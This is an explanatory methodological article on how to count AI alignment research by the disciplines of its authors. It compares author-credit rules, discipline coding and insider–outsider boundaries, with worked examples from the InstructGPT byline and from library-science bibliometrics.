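# How to Code the Discipline of Alignment Researchers and Their Papers

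## What a count by discipline measures, and where choices enter

A disciplinary tally is a count of contributions to a research field, sorted by the disciplines of the people credited with them. People who make one for AI alignment usually want to know how much of the research comes from people trained outside machine learning. Those who think the field owes its progress to machine-learning specialists expect a small share, while those who think it owes a lot to psychologists, physicists or the self-taught expect a larger one. The same papers can often support either view, depending on how contributions are counted.

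Alignment researchers study how to build and deploy AI systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human oversight. This is roughly the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which funds work in the field. A well-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

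The mix of disciplines in alignment research matters to funders. UK AISI and its partners have put together £27m for alignment research, and the first 60 grants went to projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, because the institute believes that progress needs many disciplines. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argued for this in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. By Irving's account, people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches, so a newcomer may be more likely to find an idea that transforms the field than in a mature one.

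A tally covers only past work and cannot test that directly. If few outsiders have worked on alignment, they will hold a small share of the credit even if each did more than the average specialist. Judging how productive they are would also take a headcount.

### Who writes alignment research

Before coding authors, the person making the tally has to choose a set of papers, and researchers disagree about what belongs in it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The papers fall into two camps, one concerned with deceptive systems and threats to human survival, the other with present harms such as social bias. The camps barely mix, with homophily (the tendency of links to stay within a camp) at 83.1%. Researchers in both camps want more investment in alignment but mean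 different things by the word. A tally that includes the ethics papers will probably contain more social scientists and philosophers than one limited to technical safety. Drawing the papers from machine-learning conferences presumably favours machine-learning specialists, since they publish there.

Much of the literature is published outside conferences. For its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research went through preprints and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish their work, and collected about 800 links. Some of the bylines (the ordered lists of authors) give only a team name, such as "Anthropic Alignment Science Team", or a forum username. OpenAI now puts a large amount of its public safety work into system cards, the long documents that accompany its models.

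How much of this gets counted depends on which sources the counter searches. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They started with OpenAlex, an open database of publications, but it held no papers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so they took those from the company's website. They left out system cards. Anyone relying on OpenAlex alone would have missed one of the field's main employers and might not have noticed.

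In 2024 MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them, a little under half, answered. The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40%, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. Yet 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum closely tied to the Alignment Forum (45%). People who stayed in the field may have been more likely to reply, so the publication figure could be too high. A rule that codes people by the field of their doctorate could not classify the 80% of respondents who don't have one.

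Company researchers are no easier to code. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience when they joined. About half have PhDs, and some never went to college. Engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors. In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes its researchers as a single team working on a few large efforts, which helps explain why company papers can have long author lists. If the people on its alignment papers resemble its technical staff, coding them by what they did before joining would class roughly half of them as outsiders, while coding them by their current job would class almost none that way.

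### Credit, discipline and boundary

After collecting the papers, the person counting has to decide which authors get credit and how much, what discipline each credited author has, and where to draw the line between insiders and outsiders. Each decision needs a coding rule, a written instruction for assigning a paper or person to a category, so that two people coding the same byline get the same result.

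The credit rule determines which of a paper's authors count, and with what weight. The simplest version gives all the credit to one author, usually the first or last in the byline. Full counting gives every author one whole credit. Fractional counting divides one credit among a paper's authors, equally unless stated otherwise. Position-weighted counting divides that credit unequally, according to place in the byline.

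These are families of methods more than single rules. Marianne Gauffriau's review *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (2020) identifies 32 distinct methods in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Of these, 20 divide the credit by place in the byline. Gauffriau had earlier checked 99 bibliometric studies and found that the choice of method could affect the results in two thirds of them. Many bibliometric studies give no explicit reason for the method they use.

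The tally by Strauss and colleagues suggests how large the effect is in AI safety. They sorted papers by institution rather than discipline, but the arithmetic is the same. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Every paper in their set had at least one author at one of the eleven institutions, but many also had co-authors elsewhere, so giving each institution only its own authors' share shrank the sample by around two fifths.

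A discipline rule assigns each person to a discipline. It might use their highest degree, their most recent degree (as in the tally of Alignment Forum authors in *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety*), their current job or their publication record, and these can easily give different answers. For example, Trenton Bricken works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Bricken has a PhD in systems biology from Harvard and an undergraduate degree in a self-made major called "Minds and Machines: Biological and Artificial Intelligence", according to *Trenton Bricken*, a short profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Bricken is a biologist by doctorate and something close to a machine-learning specialist by job, and the undergraduate degree is hard to assign to any discipline.

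All of these rules classify people rather than publications or ideas, an older distinction that Wang and Schneider (2018) discuss in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*. A machine-learning specialist who borrows a theorem from economics therefore adds nothing to the count of outsiders, while an economist who joins a team and writes an ordinary machine-learning paper does add to it. Finding out where the field's ideas come from requires a different or additional measure.

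The remaining choice is where to draw the boundary between insiders and outsiders. An insider is a person whose coded discipline falls within the set taken as the home discipline, and an outsider is anyone else. Here the home discipline is machine learning unless stated otherwise. Irving's list of people who might see something new in alignment includes complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists. But most people would call learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how well a program can learn from data, a part of machine learning. Some of the newcomers Irving hopes for would therefore be counted as insiders.

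How finely the categories are divided has a similar effect. Wang and Schneider compare the OECD classification, which has around 40 categories at its lower level, with that of the Web of Science publication database, which has about 250. The same body of work can look more interdisciplinary under the finer scheme simply because it spans more categories. They conclude that there is no one true classification and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the study. In an alignment tally, a complexity theorist would count as an insider under a scheme with a single heading for all of computing, but as an outsider under one that separates theory from machine learning.

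Rules for breaking ties can also shift the boundary. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author one institution, and when an author had several, they chose one of the eleven they were studying if they could. This sensibly avoids counting anyone twice, but it also moves credit towards the studied group. A discipline rule that counted anyone with a machine-learning credential as a machine-learning specialist would similarly lower the total for outsiders.

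### The outsider share

The three choices meet in one formula. The outsider share is the part of all credit in a tally that goes to outsiders:

outsider share = sum of (credit weight × outsider value) ÷ sum of credit weights

Both sums run over every author on every paper. The credit rule determines the credit weight. The discipline rule and the boundary together determine the outsider value, which is 1 for an outsider, 0 for an insider, and a fraction for someone the coder regards as partly both.

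An invented paper has five authors. The first is a psychologist and the other four are machine-learning specialists. The paper's outsider share depends on how credit is assigned. If only the first author counts, the psychologist gets all the credit and the outsider share is 100%. If only the last author counts, a machine-learning specialist gets all the credit and the share is 0%. If credit is split equally, each author gets one fifth and the share is 20%.

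Suppose the psychologist earned a doctorate in psychology and has since worked in machine learning for six years. A coder who goes by current work will classify the psychologist as a machine-learning specialist and enter an outsider value of 0, which makes all three figures 0%. A coder who cannot decide might enter 0.5.

| Credit rule | First author coded as psychologist (value 1) | Coded as half and half (value ½) | Coded as machine-learning specialist (value 0) |
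|---|---|---|---|
| First author only | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Last author only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 20% | 10% | 0% |

For a single paper, the outsider share is an average of the authors' outsider values, weighted by the credit rule, so the credit rule can change the result only when those values differ. The discipline rule sets the values themselves. It can change a paper's share from none to all, or the reverse, and there are many chances for this in a field where so many people have changed subject. The choice of discipline rule may matter more than whether first authors get more credit than last authors.

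When a count covers several papers, the effect of the credit rule also depends on team size. With the psychologist again coded as an outsider, both methods give outsiders 20% of the credit for the invented five-author paper. The results differ once the count also includes a forum post that an economist wrote alone. Full counting gives each author one credit per publication, so outsiders get two of six credits, or 33%. Fractional counting gives each publication one credit, so outsiders get all of the credit for the post and a fifth of the credit for the paper, or 60% of the total. If the coder then moves the psychologist into machine learning, the outsider share falls to 17% under full counting and 50% under fractional counting.

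The gap arises because full counting gives a five-person team five times the weight of a lone author, whereas fractional counting gives every publication the same weight. The gap could be large in a literature that ranges from one-person forum posts to company papers with long bylines, and the choice of method will shift the balance between outsiders and insiders if outsiders are more likely to write alone. It is not obvious which method treats the economist and the team more fairly, since the post may have taken a weekend and the paper may have taken five people a year.

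## Crediting one author: the first or the last

First-author counting gives all the credit for a paper to the first name in the byline, and last-author counting gives it to the last. Corresponding-author counting gives it to the person who handles communication with the journal. All three methods give the same result for a forum post with a single author, but they can credit three different people when a work has three or more authors.

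Whether crediting the first or last author picks the right person depends on what the order of the names means, which varies. Perhaps the most common practice is to list authors by decreasing contribution, according to *Every Author as First Author* (2023). Many researchers in human-computer interaction and data visualisation instead use the "sentinel" ordering described in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026). It puts the main contributor first, the main supervisor last, and the others in between, usually by decreasing contribution. The names alone don't show which ordering was used, so the last author could be the main supervisor or the person who contributed least.

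### The case for the first author

In most experimental fields, the first author did most of the work. In biology and medicine, the first author is usually the person who had the idea and did most of the research, according to *Measuring institutional research productivity for the life sciences* (2013). *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar assumption about computing, sorting about 1.4 million papers by their first and last authors because these two usually play the main roles. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated who wrote what and also found that first authors wrote more than their coauthors. If a tally can name only one person per paper, the first author is probably the best guess at who made it.

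The rule also saves time, because the slow part of a disciplinary tally is finding out what each person studied and where they have worked. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that papers at AI conferences had about 4.5 authors on average in 2020–2024. Coding every author of a thousand such papers could mean looking up somewhat fewer than 4,500 people, since some will appear more than once. Counting only first authors means looking up a thousand at most, which leaves more time to check each one.

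Finally, two coders will agree on which name comes first, even if they disagree about whether a computational neuroscientist counts as a machine-learning specialist.

First-author counting may have a further advantage for alignment. Engineers are often first authors at Anthropic, so this method should include hands-on staff without doctorates, whom a rule that favours senior people would tend to miss.

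### The case for the last author

The last author often ran the group, chose the problem and decided which methods to try. In *The α-Index*, Angelakis (2026) proposes scoring researchers by their place in the byline. The proposal treats first authors as the people who carry out the work and last authors as those who lead it and are responsible for it, but only in fields where the two places have those meanings.

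Someone who wants to know which disciplines steer alignment research has good reason to prefer the last author. Suppose a physicist runs a group of machine-learning students, picks their projects, and is the last author on their papers. Counting by first author would credit every paper to machine learning and miss the physicist's influence, which counting by last author would show.

The choice between first and last author matters more when groups collaborate. *Measuring institutional research productivity for the life sciences* explains that in joint life-science projects, when one institution supplies the first author, the other usually supplies the last. If a neuroscience group and a machine-learning group followed this pattern on a joint paper, the first-author and last-author rules would each credit a different discipline and ignore the other.

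Last authors don't always lead the work. In research generally, the last author is normally the most senior researcher but often contributed less directly, according to *Author placement in Computer Science* (Fernandes, Costa and Cortez, 2021). *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (Khan and Tozal, 2025) argues that the last place attracts well-known guests who did almost nothing, managers who pressed junior colleagues to add them, and friends who trade authorship. It also describes "passive" authors, such as laboratory directors who read the manuscript shortly before submission while a postdoc, often listed second in the byline, does the real supervising.

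Khan and Tozal show that the number of authors per paper has grown in many disciplines over 34 years. Bigger projects could explain much of that growth, so it can't be used to estimate how often the last author contributed little. They propose listing all authors in order of contribution. If alignment researchers did this, counting only the last author would credit the person who contributed least to each paper.

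Counting last authors also favours older researchers. Some will have finished their degrees before many universities taught machine learning as a separate subject, and a rule that codes discipline by degree would count them as outsiders even after decades in the field. Switching from first to last authors could therefore raise the outsider share without reflecting who is entering alignment now.

### The corresponding author

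Corresponding-author counting seems to avoid these problems, because the authors choose who will answer for the paper. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a five-author paper whose fourth author is the corresponding author. Switching from first-author to corresponding-author counting moves the credit from the first author to the fourth, who works for a different organisation in a different country.

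*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) points out that the corresponding author need not be a senior figure who supervised the project. The corresponding author is usually the first author, although in recent years the role has been moving towards middle and last authors. A tally that covers many years could therefore credit mostly first authors in its early papers and more senior people in its later ones. The outsider share might then rise or fall simply because teams had changed whom they name as corresponding author.

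The rule also leaves gaps in this literature, because a forum post has no journal to correspond with and its author may have given only a username.

### Alphabetical bylines

In some fields the order of names doesn't indicate who did what. *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (Waltman, 2012) estimates how often joint papers deliberately list their authors alphabetically. Across all fields the share fell from 8.9% in 1981 to 3.7% in 2011, but in 2007–2011 it was 73% in mathematics, 58% in economics, 39% in philosophy, 35% in statistics and 33% in theoretical computer science.

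These figures exclude bylines that are alphabetical by accident. If *n* authors order their names by some criterion unrelated to the alphabet, the chance that the result is alphabetical anyway is 1/*n*!, which is one in two for two authors and one in 120 for five. For a set of papers that all have *n* authors, Waltman's correction is:

deliberate share = (observed alphabetical share − 1/*n*!) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*!)

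If 80% of a set of two-author papers list their names alphabetically, about 60% of the set is alphabetical by choice. The formula works only for groups of papers. For a single paper, a coder can be fairly sure that five names in alphabetical order were put that way deliberately, but cannot tell with two names unless a footnote explains the order.

Alphabetical order probably distorts a large tally less than one might expect. If surnames have nothing to do with discipline, first-author counting amounts to picking one author at random. On a paper by an economist and three machine-learning specialists, it would pick the economist a quarter of the time, which matches the economist's share under an equal split. Over hundreds of such papers, the outsider share should be close to the fractional-counting figure, but over ten it could be far off in either direction by chance. The same is true of last-author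 counting.

Alphabetical author order is common in fields such as mathematics, economics and learning theory, which are among those that UK AISI wants to bring into alignment. A first-author tally would therefore credit the main contributor on most experimental papers, but whoever comes first alphabetically on many papers from the disciplines it is meant to detect. Splitting credit equally on alphabetical papers avoids this problem, but the tally then uses two credit rules.

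### Shared first authorship

Many papers include a note that two or more authors contributed equally. First-author counting then gives all the credit to the one listed first, though the authors may have chosen the order by seniority, negotiation or a coin toss. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* mentions that even with such a note, authors argue about whose name should come first.

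How much this matters depends on how common the notes are. *Female citation impact superiority 1996-2018 in six out of seven English-speaking nations* (2019) codes papers by the gender of their first author and treats shared credit as a smaller source of error than alphabetical order. Shared credit seemed to be rarer, although apparently nobody had counted it on a large scale, and it usually involves only two people, so at least half of the coding would be right anyway.

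Shared credit is no longer rare in biomedicine. Xu (2026), in *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship*, analysed about 480,000 biomedical papers from 2010–2024 whose database records mark at least two authors as equal contributors. Two authors shared the credit in 73% of these papers, three in 17%, and four or more in the rest. In the median journal that used equal-contribution notes, the share of articles with one rose from about 19% in 2015 to about 30% in 2024. Some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping.

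Xu also looked at where these authors stand in the byline, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. About 38% were very close to 0, and a smaller cluster was near 1. That 38% is close to the maximum possible, because each paper has only one author in first place and an average of roughly 2.4 equal contributors. Even if every note included the first author, first authors would make up only about 41% of the total. The figure therefore suggests that most of the notes include the first author.

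No comparable count seems to exist for machine-learning conferences. Xu's method would be hard to copy because it relies on author tags from biomedical databases and misses notes that appear only in a footnote. Anyone counting the practice in alignment would probably have to read the papers' footnotes.

A coder can handle shared first authorship by splitting the credit among everyone named in the note. This changes the result only when their disciplines differ. If a psychologist and a machine-learning specialist are joint first authors, for example, the paper's outsider share is 50% instead of 0% or 100%. Counting by corresponding author needs a similar rule, since about a third of the papers in Xu's data had more than one.

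### The InstructGPT byline

Company papers can combine several of these complications. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make OpenAI's GPT-3 language model better at following instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The paper has 20 authors, who are not listed alphabetically. Stars mark the first six and the last three as "primary authors." The footnote explaining the stars describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, names Ryan Lowe (the last author) and Jan Leike (second to last) as the team leads, and gives Lowe's email address for correspondence.

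| Rule | Who gets credit | Share each |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Long Ouyang | 1 |
| Last author | Ryan Lowe | 1 |
| Corresponding author | Ryan Lowe | 1 |
| Both team leads | Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe | 1/2 |
| Primary authors at the front | Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin | 1/6 |
| All primary authors | The same six, plus Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe | 1/9 |

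The byline looks like a sentinel ordering with several people at each end. First-author counting credits only one of the six primary authors at the front. Last-author counting credits a leader, Lowe, but leaves out Leike, who had the same title. Corresponding-author counting adds nothing here, since it also credits Lowe.

The footnote helps, but the coder still has to decide whom to count as a first author. Ouyang and colleagues call nine people "primary" authors but don't say that the nine did similar amounts of work. The footnote also doesn't explain why Christiano, who was not one of the two leads, is listed with them at the end. Coders are therefore making an assumption whether they treat all nine as joint first authors or only the first six.

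Author order is even less informative in other company papers. Google's paper on its Gemini 2.5 models has 3,295 authors, and the initials of the first 43 spell a sentence about how quickly Gemini can think, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. First-author counting would give all the credit to someone whose first name begins with the first letter of that sentence.

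### One name for a whole team

The main objection to all these rules is that they credit one person for a team's work, and teams are growing. AI conference papers had an average of about 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in the early 2020s. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the average roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). A rule that credits one person per paper would have credited 40% of the names on AI conference papers in the early 2000s, but only 22% in the early 2020s and 5% of those on the InstructGPT paper.

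Counting only the first or only the last author leaves out middle authors, who may not be a representative sample of all authors. A psychologist who designs a questionnaire for a machine-learning team, for example, will often be a middle author and get no credit under either rule. If researchers from other fields mostly join alignment projects as specialists of this kind, both rules will understate their share.

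A one-author rule can leave out many of the papers an institution contributed to. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports a count by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who sorted more than 5,000 papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, by institution. Tsinghua University had at least one author on 332 papers but the first author on only 174. It ranked first either way, and the same four Chinese universities filled the top places, so the choice of rule changed the totals much more than the top of the ranking. Rankings of disciplines might be less stable, because a large university has people in every position on a byline, whereas a discipline that mostly supplies specialists does not.

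Some researchers object to singling out individuals. When an OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry, the paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. A blogger then named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should pick out the people at the end of the process. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a later post on the same blog, accepts this but argues that a published version should list everyone who worked on the model, much as the ATLAS Collaboration listed nearly three thousand physicists at the end of its Higgs boson paper. Until a company does that, such papers name no first or last author whose discipline can be coded. The alignment posts signed only by a team at Anthropic raise the same problem.

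Defenders of one-author rules can reply that a tally may be meant to measure leadership rather than labour. Suppose a philosopher conceives and directs a project that needs eleven engineers. An equal split gives philosophy about 8% of the credit, which seems a poor description of a paper that would not exist without the philosopher. Counting the engineers mostly adds noise if the aim is to learn which disciplines produce the people who start and direct alignment projects.

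This is a good reason to credit fewer people, but it does not settle which place in the byline to use. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* counts anyone who has been a first or corresponding author as a leader, while Angelakis looks for leadership at the end of the byline. On the InstructGPT paper, both definitions would include Lowe, but only the first definition would include Ouyang. Neither would include Leike unless the coder had read the footnote.

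## Sharing the credit among all authors

Full counting gives each of a paper's *n* authors one credit, while fractional counting gives each of them 1/*n*, whatever the order of the names. The paper therefore has a total weight of *n* under full counting and 1 under fractional counting (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016, *Constructing bibliometric networks*). Full counts add up to more than the number of papers whenever any paper has more than one author. For example, a hundred five-author papers produce 500 credits.

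### Participation and contribution

Gauffriau found that bibliometric studies gave participation as a reason for full counts, and contribution as a reason for both full and fractional counts. A full count is suited to measuring how often psychologists take part in alignment research. A fractional count is better for estimating how much of the research they produced, if authors contribute about equally or the differences average out over many papers.

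Some other reasons for full counting are practical. A search of Web of Science or Scopus for papers from Denmark returns every paper with at least one Danish address, so a full count for Denmark takes no extra work. Researchers also tend to count their own papers this way, since a joint paper takes up one line on a CV like any other. Fractional counting might also discourage collaboration, because every added co-author reduces everyone else's share. That is a serious worry when careers depend on the count, but probably not for a tally of disciplines.

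The main objection to full counting is that it counts a joint paper several times. Waltman and van Eck make this point about citation comparisons, where full counting favours fields in which co-authorship is common and associated with extra citations. A tally of disciplines can have the same problem even if it ignores citations, because disciplines whose members work in big teams will get more credits per paper.

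"Full counting" can also mean giving one credit to each country or institution on a paper, however many of its people are authors. Many studies count this way, and Gauffriau calls it whole counting. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) compares the methods on a paper with seven authors, four from one institute, two from another and one from a third. The table below replaces the institutes with disciplines.

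| Method | Machine learning (4 authors) | Psychology (2) | Economics (1) | Total | Outsider share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, by author | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 43% |
| Fractional counting, by author | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1 | 43% |
| Whole counting, by discipline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| One credit split among disciplines | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 67% |

The psychologists and the economist are a minority of the authors but represent two of the three disciplines, so counting by discipline gives them most of the credit. The result also depends on how finely the coder divides the disciplines. Merging psychology and economics into "social science" lowers the outsider share under whole counting from 67% to 50%. Gauffriau describes the same effect with countries. On a paper that lists ten countries, including England, Scotland and Wales, each country's share rises from 1/10 to 1/8 when the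 coder merges those three into the United Kingdom.

Counting by author avoids this, and it usually gives a more believable result when most of the authors come from one organisation. Waltman and van Eck imagine a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. Splitting the credit equally between organisations gives each 0.5, while splitting it equally between authors gives the organisations 0.9 and 0.1. The byline doesn't show which split is closer to the truth, but nine people will usually have done more of the work than one.

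### Weighting by place in the byline

Position-weighted counting also divides one credit among all the authors, but gives more to those near the front. Three common formulas give author *i* of *n* the following share:

- harmonic: (1/*i*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)
- arithmetic: (*n* + 1 − *i*) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
- geometric: 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

Under the harmonic formula the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. Arithmetic shares go down in equal steps. Geometric shares halve with each place. In each formula the division makes the shares add up to 1. For a paper with five authors they come to:

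| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Geometric | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If the only outsider is a psychologist who is listed first, the paper's outsider share is 44%, 33% or 52%, depending on the formula. If the psychologist designed a questionnaire and is listed third, the share is 15%, 20% or 13%. These results are less extreme than the 100% or 0% that first-author counting would give, but they still depend on authors being listed in order of contribution, largest first.

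That assumption fails badly when the people who led the work are listed last. With 20 authors, harmonic counting gives the first author about 28% of the credit and the last about 1.4%, compared with 5% each under an equal split. On the 20-author InstructGPT paper, the two team leads listed last, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, would get less than 3% between them. Under geometric counting, Lowe would get about one millionth of the credit.

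The geometric formula also gives the first author slightly more than half the credit, however many authors there are. On a long byline, it therefore works much like first-author counting, except that the other authors share the remaining credit very unevenly. Gauffriau considers a fixed share for one author a weakness in a counting method because it leaves less for each of the others as teams grow.

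A coder could fix the harmonic formula by moving the leads forward before applying it. With Lowe in second place and Leike in third, they would get about 14% and 9%. Other methods in Gauffriau's review use information beyond the order of names. One gives the senior author twice the credit of each junior author, and another splits all the credit equally among the principal investigators (the researchers in charge of a project). But someone would have to decide who was senior or in charge, which may be hard for hundreds of papers. Switching between formulas also makes it harder to see why a total has changed.

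Few position-weighted formulas are widely used, though some have weights based on surveys of authors. Only three of the 32 methods in Gauffriau's review appeared in four or more research evaluations. Equal shares are surely wrong for most individual papers, but the coder can assign them without knowing what the order of names meant.

### Between equal shares and full credit

The choice between full and fractional counting need not be all or nothing. In 2019 Sivertsen, Rousseau and Zhang proposed modified fractional counting, which covers the whole range between them. Each author of an *n*-author paper gets:

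credit per author = (1/*n*)^(1/*k*)

The person counting chooses *k*, which can be any number from 1 upwards. At *k* = 1, the formula gives equal fractional shares, and as *k* grows, each author's credit approaches 1, as in full counting. At *k* = 2, each author gets one over the square root of the number of authors. Each author on a five-author paper then gets 0.45, for a total of 2.24, and each author on a hundred-author paper gets 0.10, for a total of 10.

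Egghe and Rousseau prove that the result is a weighted geometric average of the two extremes, (1/*n*)^λ × 1^(1−λ), where the weight λ = 1/*k* is the same for every team size. They also show that no ordinary weighted average of 1/*n* and 1 reproduces the formula for every team size. The difference is large for long bylines. With a hundred authors, the ordinary halfway point between 0.01 and 1 is 0.505, which would make the paper weigh about 50, five times its weight under the formula at *k* = 2.

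In the earlier invented example of a five-author paper with one psychologist and a forum post by a lone economist, the outsider share was 33% under full counting and 60% under fractional counting. At *k* = 2, it is 45%.

A coder can apply the method to a group, such as a discipline, by adding up its members' credits. If two of five authors are psychologists, psychology gets 0.89 at *k* = 2. Sivertsen and colleagues instead took the root of the group's fraction of the authors, 2/5, which gives 0.63. Adding up credits changes how much each paper weighs but not its outsider share. Taking the root of the group's fraction changes both. On the seven-author paper, it raises the outsider share from 43% to 46% if the coder treats all outsiders as one group, and to 55% if psychology and economics are separate.

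Taking the square root of the fraction also gives more credit to groups whose members are spread across more papers. Egghe and Rousseau compare an institution that has three authors on one five-author paper with another that has one author on each of three such papers. The members' individual credits add up to the same total for both institutions, but the root method gives the first 0.77 and the second 1.34. If outsiders in alignment mostly join teams one at a time, this method would give them more credit than an equal split would. Adding up the individual credits seems safer for a disciplinary tally, since the outsiders' share should not rise merely because they are on different teams.

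This mathematics does not determine the right value of *k*. The proposal was originally meant to compare research effort in a balanced way across fields with different publishing habits, and Egghe and Rousseau largely set practical questions aside. The formula is probably most useful as a check. If the outsider share stays on the same side of 50% at *k* = 1, *k* = 2 and under full counting, readers need not worry much about how the counter treated team size.

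### How far the totals move

The counting method can greatly change a country's publication score. Gauffriau, Larsen and colleagues (2008), in *Comparisons of results of publication counting using different methods*, analysed publications from 1981 to 2002 and found that one country's score fell by 72% when they moved from whole to fractional counting. This means that the country's average share of the papers it took part in was only 28%. The score of a country whose researchers never published with foreign co-authors would not have changed.

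Whole counting therefore favours countries that cooperate a lot internationally, and the gap between the methods has been widening as cooperation increases and teams grow. The choice of method also changes the order of countries, because some lose much more than others when credit is shared. Gauffriau and Larsen conclude in *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies* (2005) that nobody should compare rankings made with different methods, and they prefer fractional counting.

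Disciplines that mostly supply one or two specialists to other people's projects are much like countries with many foreign partners. Their part in alignment will look large under whole counting and small under fractional counting. Both results would be accurate, because many papers have authors from such a discipline, but those authors write only a small part of each paper.

The 2025 tally of AI papers by Strauss and colleagues shows a similar effect in a field closer to alignment. When they credited each institution only with its own authors' share of each paper, the universities' total for generative AI research fell 41%, from 6,104 papers to 3,578, while the companies' total fell 29%, from 2,157 to 1,527. The companies' part of the combined total rose from 26% to 30%, apparently because the university papers had more co-authors from elsewhere.

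The change is about as small for safety and reliability papers. Before the adjustment, companies accounted for 383 of the 1,178 papers, or 33%. After it, safety made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities', which puts companies' share of safety research at roughly 36%.

Whether the tally counts papers or citations matters much more here than how it splits the credit. The companies' share of all generative AI research is 60% by fractional citations, twice their share by papers. A single missing paper can also change citation totals a lot. Strauss and colleagues note that the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, seems to be missing from their data. Adding it would raise OpenAI's paper count from 64 to 65 but its citations by nearly three quarters.

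### A precedent from library science

The closest precedent for counting alignment work by discipline comes from library and information science, which studies how people get access to information. Like alignment, it is a small field with many contributors from elsewhere, especially computing. *Largest contribution to LIS by external disciplines* (Vakkari, Chang and Järvelin, 2022) coded each author of articles in the 2015 volumes of 31 journals by department. It classed an article as external if none of its authors worked in a library and information science department, internal if all of them did, and mixed otherwise. It reports that 57% of articles were external.

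The same three researchers used the same data in *Disciplinary contributions to research topics and methodology in Library and Information Science* (2022), where they put the field's own share at one third, computer science's at a fifth, and that of business and economics at a sixth. *Characteristics of LIS Research Articles Affecting Their Citation Impact* (Järvelin, Chang and Vakkari, 2023) gives both sets of figures. The outsiders' 57% and the field's own third leave about a tenth unaccounted for.

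Part of the difference comes from which articles they counted. The 57% includes 167 articles that appeared in the journals but were about something else, and outsiders alone wrote 83% of those. Of the remaining 1,210 articles, 54% were external, 34% were internal and 12% were mixed, so the 57% leaves out every article that insiders and outsiders wrote together.

The one-third figure uses a different unit, the pair of an article and a discipline. With this whole counting by discipline, an article by two computer scientists and a librarian makes two pairs, one for computer science and one for library science. Library scholars were on 558 articles (416 internal and 142 mixed), so library science has 558 of the 1,533 pairs, or about a third (36%).

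The published numbers are enough to work out the result under several other rules:

| What the count measures | Library and information science | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Articles by one group alone, off-topic ones included | 32% | 57% |
| Articles by one group alone, off-topic ones removed | 34% | 54% |
| Articles with at least one author from the group | 46% | 66% |
| Pairs of article and discipline | 36% | 64% |
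| The same pairs, with all outside disciplines merged into one | 41% | 59% |

The outsiders' share ranges from 54% to 66%, even with the off-topic articles removed. Merging the seven outside disciplines lowers this share by five percentage points, because an article by a computer scientist and an economist then counts once for outsiders instead of twice.

The table has no row for fractional counting by author because, as Järvelin and colleagues explain, the coding ignored how many authors each discipline had on an article. Outsiders' fractional share must still lie between 54% and 66%, since they get all the credit for the external articles and some of the credit for the mixed ones. That range is narrow because only 12% of the articles were mixed. If alignment papers mix disciplines more often, as the histories of Anthropic's staff suggest they might, the range will be much wider, and a coder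 will need to record every author.

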